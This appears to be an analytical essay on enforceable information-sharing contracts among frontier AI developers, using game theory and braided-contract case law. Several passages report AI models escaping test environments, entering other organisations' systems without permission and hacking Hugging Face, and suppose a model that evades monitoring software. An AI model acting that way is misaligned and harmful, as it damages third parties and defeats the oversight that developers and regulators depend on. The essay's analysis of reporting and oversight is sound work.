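# Enforceable process duties for safety cooperation among frontier AI developers

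## Process duties and the agreements that exist today

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks for a user. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which recent reports also list under SpaceX). Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia supply them, invest in them and, in part, compete with them. Chinese developers compete with all of these companies.

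A dangerous model from any one of these companies could harm people who have never dealt with that company. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that during 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment. In four of Anthropic's cases, the models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

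Developers have responded to these worries mostly with voluntary promises. A contract would be more binding, but a contract between rivals to "build safe models" would be of little use, because no judge could tell whether a party had kept it. They could instead commit to specific procedures, such as sending a report, running a test, giving a warning or attending a meeting.

### Why no developer wants to slow down alone

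In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Any of them could have slowed his own company that week. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that did not want to lose the country's lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

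*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI put off its own share offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence, but was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A company in that position can hardly risk letting a rival's model pull ahead for six months.

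Pressure to move faster also affects testing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times investigation into OpenAI, whose models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The newspaper reported that staff had raised concerns about the models' cybersecurity months before the hack, but nobody had acted on those concerns, while executives pressed for faster testing.

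Game theory can help separate two reasons for racing that are easy to confuse. Suppose two developers each choose to slow down or to race. Each values both slowing at 4, racing while the other slows at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing alone at 0. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters much.) A developer that puts the chance of its rival slowing at *p* expects 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Slowing is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. In this situation, which economists call a stag hunt, both developers would prefer to slow down together, but both may race because neither is confident enough that the other will slow.

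If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the first company to market takes most of it, and the other payoffs stay the same, then racing yields 3*p* + 2. That is more than the 4*p* from slowing for any value of *p*, so a developer does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance is therefore useless. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival does.

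Much of the disagreement over voluntary agreements is about which of these games the developers are playing. If it is the stag hunt, regular and honest information about what rivals are doing may be enough. The public statements of September 2026 fit that reading, but they are weak evidence, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same things. Amodei has argued that, between rival countries, going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If that also holds for rival companies, the gain from racing alone is small and the stag hunt is the better model.

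### Duties a contract could contain

A process duty is a promise to follow a stated procedure, whatever the result. An outcome duty is a promise to bring about a particular result. A lift company takes on a process duty if it promises to inspect a lift on the first Monday of every month and sign the logbook. If it promises that the lift will not break down this year, it takes on an outcome duty, and it is in breach if the lift does break down, however careful its inspections were.

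The second distinction is between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if the parties to an agreement can see it, even if they can't prove it to anyone else. Two flatmates both know which of them cleans the kitchen properly, but neither could prove it to a judge. A fact is verifiable if someone can prove it to an outsider with the power to impose a penalty, such as a court, an arbitrator or an auditor. The date the rent arrived is verifiable because the bank has a record of it.

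Some outcomes can be verified by anyone, as with the stopped lift. For AI, though, people are roughly right when they treat processes as verifiable and outcomes as unverifiable. A model's safety is hard to verify because the harm may be rare, may come years later and may depend on what users do, and because experts disagree about what counts as safe enough. If a model has done no damage so far, that may be due to luck rather than safety.

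Process duties have a weakness of their own because parts of them can be hard to verify. If a company promises to report every serious incident within three days, the date on a report shows whether it was late. It is much harder to verify that a company that reported nothing had no serious incidents. So each duty needs checking clause by clause to see what can be verified.

A contract between frontier developers could include four process duties. First, each developer would report incidents and near misses to the others. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped a limit set on it, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm. Second, each developer would open its models to joint evaluation, in which a rival, or both companies together, test a model under rules agreed beforehand. Third, each developer would give notice before a model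 crosses a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which extra safeguards are required. Fourth, all developers would follow an escalation procedure that sets out who must hear of a growing danger, who must then meet, and what they must decide.

Three tests help to judge them. The first is verifiability, as just defined. The second is competitive disadvantage, which is how much a duty sets a company back against its rivals through expense, delay, leaked know-how, damage to its reputation or legal exposure. Legal exposure is easy to underrate. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident and that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If a developer sends its rivals a frank account of what went wrong, future plaintiffs could use that account against it.

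The third test is precedent, meaning whether companies in another industry already do the same thing, and on what terms. In the Associated Press story, Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. Airlines are also a useful comparison because they compete hard on fares and routes, and a crash at one airline frightens passengers on all of them.

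### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The existing arrangement closest to these duties is the information-sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. From the start, its mandate included setting up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. On 28 March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member firm had signed the agreement.

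The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). The second is threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members may share clues about who the attackers are and how they work. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

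Sharing is voluntary and confined to member firms. The public descriptions give the purpose of the sharing more than they list what a company may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum calls the sharing "narrowly scoped" and directs it at risks to national security and public safety. Lawyers for the member firms helped define the scope and the legal protections. The stated purpose suggests that a company could not use news of a rival's dangerous new capability to speed up its own product plans, but only the agreement's wording could settle this, and the Forum has not published it.

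Before the agreement, the Forum tested information sharing with briefings on material that members were publishing anyway, including OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models and several jailbreak techniques that Anthropic had found. The Forum made sure that the right researchers at the other firms heard about them. This kind of sharing takes little effort and is useful, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. It is also the easy case, because the company had already decided to publish the information.

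The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reports that, in the agreement's first year, member firms shared information in the covered areas, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. According to the update, this supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to produce documents and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that might come from a student or an attacker. It planned a pilot with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers.

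All this comes from the Forum's own account, which contains no figures. An outsider cannot learn from it how many items the members exchanged, how long a company held a discovery before sharing it, or whether all six contributed or only one. The members presumably know who shares, so sharing is observable among them but not verifiable by outsiders.

Incidents are also not a separate category. A company could share a model's escape from a test environment under one of the three headings, as a flaw or as evidence of autonomy, but no heading calls for reporting the event itself. The Forum appears to regard incident reporting as a separate channel. In its update, it discusses making the agreement work alongside incident-reporting schemes as these emerge, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists a May 2026 issue brief whose title names information sharing, incident reporting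 and incident response separately.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a second agreement, the Accord, this time in public. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as *AISN #83* explains (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Four of the companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, are also members of the Forum. The other two, xAI and Nvidia, were not parties to the Forum's 2025 agreement. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord.

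The document fills one page, with a second for the signatures, and Trump published it on social media. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its makers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks among others. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
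2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees to it that the company deals with identified issues.

Most of this consists of process duties that are fairly easy to verify. Documents can show whether a company has a review team, a contract with an auditor and a board committee. The sentence about hacking imposes an outcome duty, and the events of 2026 suggest that the signatories cannot be sure of keeping it. Once a break-in comes to light, though, this is one of the easier outcome duties to verify, because the victim has logs.

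The Accord's only term on relations between the rival companies is a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. Within each company, control teams and auditors report to the board, but none of the four layers requires a developer to tell another developer anything.

The White House also did not announce any penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. On the day, Basu reports, Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now accepting responsibility.

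Deadlines were added on 3 December. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that the companies are to have their internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and their internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. The outside evaluators are therefore due a month before the controls they are to audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the same order of events.

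Press accounts differ on whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse says they are, whereas Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as describing "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". Semafor's description seems more accurate, since LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

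A date is still useful, because adding "by 31 December" to "Companies should engage an auditor" makes it possible to check whether a company has complied. But the date does not specify how much the auditor will be allowed to see. Amodei's essay of September 2026 was more exact on that point. ABC News reported that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. A court could check whether evaluators had received these things. However, the commitment was unilateral, and a company can usually withdraw a promise it made to nobody in particular.

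After its first meeting, in October, the federal task force that oversees the Accord also told the developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But a report to the task force does not by itself reach a rival developer whose model may have the same flaw.

The most recent and vaguest pledge is the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed in December 2026. The ten principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III had called in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. These are broad outcome duties, and LaCasse reports that their binding force is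 unclear.

### How far developers keep voluntary promises

The Accord had a forerunner in the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. By the following summer, sixteen companies had made them. One commitment was to share information with other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero in this area.

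A company can score zero in this study without having broken a promise, because the rubric relies on public disclosures. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them unsecured. The problem is worse for sharing between rivals, which is confidential by design. If two companies exchanged warnings every week, the rubric would pick up little of it. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should publish how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. Publishing confidential exchanges in full would defeat their purpose, so an outsider bound to confidentiality would have to verify them.

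Since 2024, a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), graded twelve of these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores depend on the choice of criteria, and a company may do more than it writes down. But a contract can enforce only what is written down, so a framework with little detail is a problem for enforcement even if the company's practice is good.

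### What is missing

Suppose a developer discovers in March that its new model can evade a type of monitoring software that four of its rivals also use. Under the Forum's agreement, it may tell them. Under the Accord, its own board should be told. The Dumfries House Principles favour transparency in general. If the developer says nothing until its product launch in June, it breaks no duty to its rivals under any of the three, and they have no claim against it even if one of them suffers the same failure in May.

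The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord will succeed only if it is backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. Federal law looks uncertain because Trump opposes it and, according to Duball, Congress was at an impasse in autumn 2026. The developers could also bind themselves by contract, within the limits that antitrust law sets on dealings between competitors.

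In the March example, such a contract would have to specify the kind of discovery that triggers a report, who must receive it, the number of hours allowed, and the penalty for sending it late or not at all. It would not have to specify whether the model was safe. Legal scholars call this kind of arrangement a braided contract, in which the exchange of information is legally binding and the joint result depends on trust and repeated dealing. Someone outside the companies, possibly the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would also have to be able to check the records.

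## Why a court can enforce information sharing when it cannot enforce safety

Drug companies, manufacturers and their suppliers were signing long, careful contracts to develop products that nobody could yet describe. The contracts set out who had to tell whom about what, and how often. Gilson, Sabel and Scott, three law professors at Columbia University, named these braided contracts, and argue in *Braiding* (2010) that the companies were right to write down duties to share information. A judge can tell whether a quarterly report arrived without knowing any chemistry.

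Frontier AI developers can't specify a safe model in advance either. But they are rivals, whereas a drug company and its research partner want the same drug to succeed. Whether the solution used in drug development would also work for AI developers depends on why it works.

### The argument for braiding

A court or arbitrator can enforce a promise only if it can verify whether the promise was kept. Courts can force both sides to hand over documents, so they may learn things that neither side could have discovered alone. But this process is slow and expensive, so companies try to write terms that are cheap to check. A precise rule ("each part must weigh two kilograms") costs less to check than a broad standard ("each part must be in excellent condition"), because a judge applying the standard must first decide what counts as excellent.

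Uncertainty about the future makes both rules and standards work badly. A rule written today may require the wrong thing next year, and whichever side it favours can then demand payment for agreeing to change it. A standard adapts better, but the judge may choose the wrong measure of compliance, and the company that made the promise will aim for whichever measure is cheapest to satisfy. In AI, a rule that a model must refuse every request on a fixed list would soon be out of date, and a standard of "reasonable safety" would leave a judge to choose between the two sides' experts.

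Companies can also enforce promises without a court, by refusing to deal with a partner that cheats or by warning others about it. Some people keep their word even against their own interest. In the experiments that Gilson and colleagues review, about half of the participants did not take advantage of others even when they would have gained by it and nobody could punish them.

This kind of enforcement is cheaper than a lawsuit, but it works only if each side can see what the other is doing. To take invented numbers, suppose two companies send each other a report every month, and each honest report has a 2% chance of looking dishonest. The companies then have a 62% chance of getting through the year's 24 reports without a false alarm. If the work is so unfamiliar that each honest report has a 10% chance of looking dishonest, that chance falls to 8%. Forgiving some apparent offences helps while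 mistakes are fairly rare, but in very uncertain conditions the companies may retaliate against each other until the relationship collapses.

Neither method therefore works when uncertainty is high. In *Contract, Uncertainty and Innovation*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott use "uncertainty" as the economist Frank Knight did, to mean something different from risk. Under uncertainty, people can't list what might happen and estimate the odds, as they can with a risk such as a house fire.

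The solution is to make only the exchange of information binding. The companies promise to share certain kinds of information at set intervals and in an agreed amount of detail, and a court can check whether they did. After a year or two, each company has a good idea of how competent the other is and whether it tends to hide bad news. It can then tell a mistake from a betrayal, so informal enforcement starts to work. The companies don't need to trust each other at the start because the exchange lets them build trust.

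Partners also become harder to replace, because a company that has spent two years learning how one partner works would have to start again with another. Economists call this a switching cost. *Contracting for Innovation*, an earlier article by Gilson, Sabel and Scott, argues that switching costs deter cheating even where the prospect of future deals would not be enough.

### The Pharmacopeia contract

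The main example in *Braiding* is a November 1997 contract between Pharmacopeia, a small drug-discovery company, and Bristol-Myers Squibb, a very large drug company. The two agreed to search libraries of chemical compounds for any that might lead to a medicine. Neither company knew which compounds, if any, would work.

The binding part mostly required openness. Each company had to send quarterly reports to a joint research committee, disclose all its inventions, keep its laboratory open to visits from the other, and allow inspection of its data and research materials. The committee had three members from each company. It met every quarter, approved an annual research plan, measured progress against benchmarks and kept detailed records.

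The committee's decisions had to be unanimous. If the members could not agree, the question went to a senior vice president at each company, and then to the two chief executives. A sceptic could easily ask for more evidence, since the committee could not act without the sceptic's vote. Having to refer disputes upward also discouraged stubbornness, because few managers want to tell an impatient boss that they couldn't settle something themselves.

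The contract left the substance of the research open. The companies only had to make "reasonable efforts" to carry out the plan. They could change the plan as they learned more, and they were not in breach if the search found nothing.

The research was to last three years, with up to two more if both companies agreed. Either company could end the contract if the other broke it or became insolvent. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which was paying for the research, could also leave if the chief executives failed to settle a dispute, but it then owed a termination fee. Unresolved disputes went to mediation and, if that failed, to three expert arbitrators.

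The companies dealt with the money separately. Bristol-Myers Squibb received a licence to develop and sell what the research produced, and had to pay royalties on sales. If it dropped a product or failed to work on it diligently, Pharmacopeia could cancel the licences and negotiate for the right to use Bristol-Myers Squibb's technology. Gilson and colleagues point out that without such terms, good results would have made each company fear that the other would take the discovery for itself, and each would have started hiding its own work.

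They chose this contract because its features are unusually clear, and they don't present it as typical. They admit that their account of why its terms fit together is a "just-so story". Still, the point about money applies to AI too. A developer will hesitate to describe a flaw in its model unless it knows beforehand what its rivals may do with the description.

### What the court punished in Lilly v. Emisphere

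A court enforced a similar contract after Eli Lilly, another large drug company, fell out with a small one called Emisphere. Emisphere made "carrier" molecules that could take protein drugs through the gut intact, so patients could swallow the drugs. The companies agreed to work together in February 1997, according to Judge Hamilton (2006) in *Eli Lilly and Co. v. Emisphere Technologies, Inc.* The contract allowed Lilly to use Emisphere's technology only within an agreed field.

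In January 2001 Lilly set up a secret team that used information from the joint project to work on many other compounds. The judge said Lilly had tried to create a "sanitized paper trail", according to BioSpace's *U.S. Federal District Court in Indianapolis Rules in Emisphere Technologies, Inc.'s Favor*. He found that Lilly had not acted in good faith and that its breach was serious enough to let Emisphere end the contracts.

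Gilson and colleagues see three ways the judge could have decided the case. He could have limited Emisphere to suing for patent infringement, which would probably have left it without a remedy. He could have held Lilly responsible for the failure to produce a working drug carrier. Instead, he enforced the promise not to misuse shared information, without judging how well the research had gone.

They call this a low-powered sanction. The label refers to the kind of conduct a court punishes, and a developer sanctioned under a braided contract could still face large losses. Patent Docs (2007) reports that the court ordered Lilly to hand over its interest in a set of inventions, and that Lilly later settled the remaining claims for $18 million. Lilly also lost what it had put into the joint project.

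The case also raises a doubt about the theory, which holds that braiding makes each company's character visible to the other. Four years of joint research did not prevent Lilly from setting up its secret team, and the joint research that followed did not expose it. Emisphere learned of the team only during the trial, through the court's power to make Lilly produce evidence.

Lawsuits uncover information slowly. Emisphere ended the arrangement in the summer of 2004, and the judgment came in January 2006, five years after Lilly had formed the team. An Emisphere executive told BioWorld that the company had "lost four years" with Lilly, a period in which AI developers replace their models several times. The executive also guessed that 90% of such disputes end in an unfair settlement.

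### Courts that enforce too little or too much

American courts have more experience with a related promise, the promise to negotiate in good faith. They used to treat an unfinished deal as either a full contract or no contract. Since the late 1980s, many have instead required the companies to make an honest attempt to reach a deal, without requiring them to reach one.

*In re Matterhorn Group* (2002) is an example. Swatch, the watchmaker, gave Matterhorn the exclusive right to seek franchises at thirty possible sites in the United States. Matterhorn agreed to investigate the sites, and Swatch agreed to process its applications promptly. Swatch delayed an application for a shop in Vail for four months, then rejected it for improper reasons. The court made Swatch repay what Matterhorn had spent on investigating the sites in question. It refused to award the profits Matterhorn might have made,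 because nobody could know whether the shop would have opened.

A much larger case concerned a company that withheld its doubts about a merger. Hexion, a chemical company, had agreed to buy Huntsman for $10.6 billion and had promised to do its best to arrange the financing. Its liability for walking away was capped at $325 million unless it knowingly broke a promise. In May 2008 Hexion began to worry that the merged company would be insolvent. Without telling Huntsman, it obtained a report that supported its fears and sent it to the banks that were going to lend the money.

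The Delaware court held that Hexion's failure to raise the problem with Huntsman was by itself a knowing breach, so the judge did not have to decide whether the merged company would have been insolvent. He ordered Hexion to keep its promises about financing but did not order it to complete the purchase. Huntsman eventually received $750 million in cash. Of these cases, this is the closest to a developer that finds a danger and fails to warn the others.

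Other courts have gone further. In *Tan v. Allwaste* (1997), Allwaste signed a letter of intent to buy a company called Geotrack if its inspection of the business turned out well. Allwaste withdrew after the inspection revealed that Geotrack had not been paying its payroll taxes. The sellers argued that Allwaste had really withdrawn because it no longer wanted to buy any companies. The court sent that question to a jury and did not limit the damages to what the sellers had spent. Allwaste had done the inspection it promised, but it still risked paying damages over a purchase it had never agreed to make.

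Even distinguished judges have blurred this distinction. In one case, Chancellor William Allen of Delaware reached what Gilson and colleagues consider the right result, but only after a full trial that he later thought might have been unnecessary. In another, Judge Richard Posner wrote that damages for negotiating in bad faith could, in rare cases, equal the value of the whole deal.

If courts do this often, companies have reason to avoid preliminary agreements, or to be so cautious under them that they learn little about each other. Gilson and colleagues argue this from theory and don't show that companies stopped signing letters of intent after *Tan*. But the same danger exists for AI developers. If a developer reports a near miss on time and a court later uses the report to make it pay for failing to prevent a similar accident, other developers' lawyers will advise them to report as little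 as possible.

### Do penalties drive out cooperation?

The best-known objection to legal penalties is that they can "crowd out" cooperation, as economists put it. It comes from a study of day-care centres. When some centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The fine had turned lateness from a way of letting other people down into a service parents could buy. In another set of experiments, people made generous offers and worked hard under agreements that relied only on trust. Once a third party could impose a fine for poor performance, both the offers and the effort fell sharply.

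Gilson and colleagues accept these findings but think they apply mainly to penalties that cover the whole relationship. Under ordinary contract law, the side in breach can lose everything it was due. A company facing that risk won't admit that it is struggling or ask to change the plan, because its partner might use the admission against it. The partner then has few chances to respond generously, and neither company learns whether the other is trustworthy. Penalizing only blatant cheating makes it safer for a company to admit problems.

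This reply is sensible, but the day-care fine was itself a small penalty for breaking a simple procedure. The effect seems to depend on whether people come to see the penalty as a price. A developer that paid a fixed fee for every late incident report might well treat lateness as a normal business expense. The experiments also tested individuals, and companies behave differently. As Gilson and colleagues note, an employee with an annual bonus may cheat a partner even when this will hurt the company later. At an AI developer, a manager who is about to launch a product may have a strong reason to delay a report that the chief executive would have sent.

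Evidence from real contracts is mixed. Jennejohn (2015), in *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, examined a broad range of alliance agreements and found many without braiding where the theory would predict it. He argues that cheating is only one of the problems partners face, and that companies choose different terms to deal with different mixtures of problems. He also disagrees about the courts, which in his reading combine several legal doctrines to deal with whatever has gone wrong rather than protecting only the exchange of information.

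These findings weaken the claim that braiding is the standard answer to uncertainty, but they don't show that it fails where companies use it. A contract between AI developers that guards only against dishonesty would miss many other problems. For example, two honest companies may define "incident" differently, or a warning may leak and help an attacker.

Jennejohn's later article, *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory* (2020), also offers some support for the theory. It compares two ways of buying weapons. The US Navy relied on personal relationships when it ordered the warship *Monitor* during the Civil War. In the "alpha contracting" of the late twentieth century, the Department of Defense and a supplier wrote the terms of a project together and sent major disputes to a joint management committee. The department and its suppliers often knew each other well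 already and expected to do business again, so they could have relied on trust. They built a formal structure anyway, and the department's own studies concluded that it increased trust.

For *Scaffolding*, Hadfield and Bozovic interviewed people at thirty California businesses about how they use their contracts. Twelve of the businesses, all small, did not consider themselves innovative. These businesses rarely looked at their contracts and instead followed the customs of their trade. A clothing manufacturer, for example, let customers cancel an order if production had barely begun, whatever the order form said.

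The other eighteen companies described relationships that mattered for innovation. They wrote detailed contracts with lawyers' help and often consulted those contracts. But they almost never expected to go to court, because lawsuits were too slow, too expensive and too damaging to their reputations. One high-tech executive cited contracts "all the time" but said that neither side intended to use one in court.

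Hadfield and Bozovic explain this by comparing a contract to scaffolding. If a partner misbehaves, a company's real recourse is to end the relationship and tell others why. This works only if people agree on what counts as misbehaviour. An established trade has customs that settle this, but a new one doesn't, so companies use the contract and their lawyers' reading of it. Some executives wrote memoranda that they knew no court would enforce, because clear terms helped both sides.

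This suggests that a contract between AI developers could be useful even if nobody sued. A written definition of a near miss would let five companies agree that the sixth had failed to report one. However, the study is small, and some of its companies were found through personal contacts. Its evidence comes from what executives said, and the contracts themselves were not collected. The findings also depend on companies having something to lose when a relationship ends.

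### From partners to rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar skills and sell competing products, whereas Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb had different skills and hoped to profit from the same product. Some of the conditions for braiding still hold between the AI developers.

Repeated dealing can discourage bad behaviour. There are only a few frontier developers, they expect to meet regularly under the Accord, and most already share information through the Frontier Model Forum. Researchers also move between them, which makes it hard to keep bad behaviour secret forever. One executive in the Hadfield and Bozovic interviews described such movement as a protection for the industry. But this restrains a company only while it cares about the future relationship. A developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead would have less reason to worry about what its rivals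 thought of it.

Uncertainty remains because developers can't list all the dangerous abilities their next models may have. Each developer also still has private information, since only it sees most of what happens in its internal tests. Other developers would therefore learn something from an honest report.

Switching costs and joint profit are much weaker, which gives a company more reason to withhold information it promised to share. Suppose it gains *G* by withholding the information, and the others find out with probability *q*. If they do, it loses future cooperation worth *V* and must spend *S* on replacing its partner. On average, the company benefits from withholding the information if *G* is greater than *q*(*V* + *S*).

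For a drug company, let *G* be 10, *V* 30, *S* 20 and *q* 0.3. The expected loss from silence is 15, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the company does better to share. An AI developer has no joint product to lose, so *V* might be 20. It can continue with its own model without its rivals, so *S* is about zero. Its expected loss is only 6. If *G* rises to 15 because a competitor may run into the same fault, the developer will keep quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 75%. All these numbers are invented, but rivalry would raise *G* and lower *V* and *S*, as in this example.

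A binding duty to share information can help by making silence easier to notice and by adding a penalty for it. The penalty matters more between rivals than between partners, because rivals lose less when cooperation ends, so a low-powered sanction may be too weak for them. A contract between AI developers would probably need a heavier penalty for hiding an incident than a research partnership would, but still no penalty for having an incident.

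Rival developers still share some risks, though. If one developer's model causes a disaster, governments may restrict all of them and customers may lose confidence in AI generally, so a warning to a rival also protects the company that sends it. After a smaller failure, customers may just move to a competitor. Developers therefore have more reason to share information about the worst dangers than about embarrassing but limited faults. In some pairs of companies, one also supplies or invests in the other, which makes the comparison with drug partners closer.

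An executive interviewed by Hadfield and Bozovic described a relationship of this mixed kind, in which the executive's company was among its partner's largest strategic threats. Their contract set out the boundaries and what would happen if the two became competitors. That is encouraging, but the two companies were still doing valuable business together when they signed the contract.

The information is also more sensitive between rivals. Pharmacopeia wanted Bristol-Myers Squibb to see how good its scientists were. An AI developer may be reassured to see a rival report its failures honestly, but it may speed up its own work if it learns that the rival's new model is more capable. A contract should therefore cover what others need to protect themselves, such as how a model got out of its test environment, and leave out how the developer trained it.

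American regulators drew a similar line in 1999, in a case that Gilson and colleagues count as an example of braiding. Intel gave its customers advance technical details of its processors so that they could design computers around them. Three of these customers complained that Intel had cut them off to gain the upper hand in patent disputes. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission barred Intel from doing this but left it free to withhold the details from companies that made competing processors. AI developers would be volunteering to share information with competitors, which the settlement did not require Intel to do.

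Finally, ordinary business partners can punish cheating by walking away without doing much harm to anyone else. But if five AI developers stopped sending warnings to a sixth that had hidden an incident, the sixth company's models would become more dangerous to the public. The five would do better to keep sending the warnings and penalize the sixth in some other way.

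## How compliance could be checked and breach penalised

Five developers can penalise a sixth for hiding an incident only if they learn that it happened. Each of the five receives a dated document when the sixth reports an incident, but if a quarter passes without a report, they cannot tell from the silence alone whether the sixth hid an incident or had none to report.

For all four duties, compliance is easier to prove than breach. A developer that tests a rival's model can produce the results it sent, but the rival can't easily prove that the developer withheld one. A notice about a capability threshold is dated, but a model can cross the threshold inside the company without anyone outside noticing. An emergency meeting has minutes, but there are none when somebody should have called a meeting and didn't.

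### What silence gives away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies will disclose nearly everything without any legal duty when people can treat silence as bad news.

Suppose ten companies each hold a different certified safety score from 1 to 10. Customers know that every company has a score, and nobody can forge one. If no company publishes its score, customers assume each has the average of 5.5, so the companies with scores of 6 or more do better to publish. Customers then know that the silent companies average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. This continues until only the company with a score of 1 is left, and it has nothing to gain by publishing.

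Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this fails if customers can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. A company with a bad score can then hide among companies that never took the test. A company that did take the test will publish its score only if it is better than what customers assume about a silent company.

As an invented example of Dye's result, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and customers think a given company has a 50% chance of having a score. The cut-off *x* must equal the average score of all silent companies, both those without a score and those hiding one below *x*. The cut-off is then about 41, so a company with a 35 stays silent and customers treat it as a 41. If customers are 90% sure that the company has a score, the cut-off falls to about 24. Companies can therefore hide less when outsiders know what information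 they must have.

It is therefore easier to check whether a company has run a test due on a known date than whether it has reported an incident that nobody outside expected. Incidents fit Dye's case closely, since a developer that reports none may truly have had none.

Suppose a developer has an incident in 60% of quarters and reports half of those incidents. Over 100 quarters, it reports 30 incidents, hides 30, and has nothing to report in the other 40 quarters. Its rivals see 70 quarters without a report, and the chance that the developer hid an incident in any given one of them is 30/70, or about 43%.

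After a silent quarter, there is a 43% chance that the developer had an incident and did not report it. That chance is too high for rivals to ignore, but it doesn't justify a penalty. If they fined the developer for every silent quarter, 57% of the fines would be undeserved. Silence is in fact weak evidence that no incident occurred, since it lowers the rivals' estimate of the chance of an incident from 60% to 43%.

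A long silence is stronger evidence of cheating, because a developer that had incidents at this rate and reported them all would go a whole year without a report only about 3% of the time. But rivals would need to know the 60% figure to draw that inference, and they don't. A careful developer might have far fewer incidents than a careless one, and a rule that treated low numbers as proof of cheating would punish it for being careful.

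### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty deters a developer from hiding an incident if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from hiding it. If a developer gains $50 million by keeping an incident quiet and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than $250 million. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, a penalty above $100 million is enough.

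The contractual penalty can be smaller when a developer would also lose future cooperation if its breach were discovered. In the earlier example, an AI developer gained 15 by staying silent, faced a 30% chance of discovery and stood to lose future cooperation worth 20. To deter silence, its total loss on discovery would have to exceed 50 (15 divided by 0.3), so the contract would need to add a penalty of more than 30.

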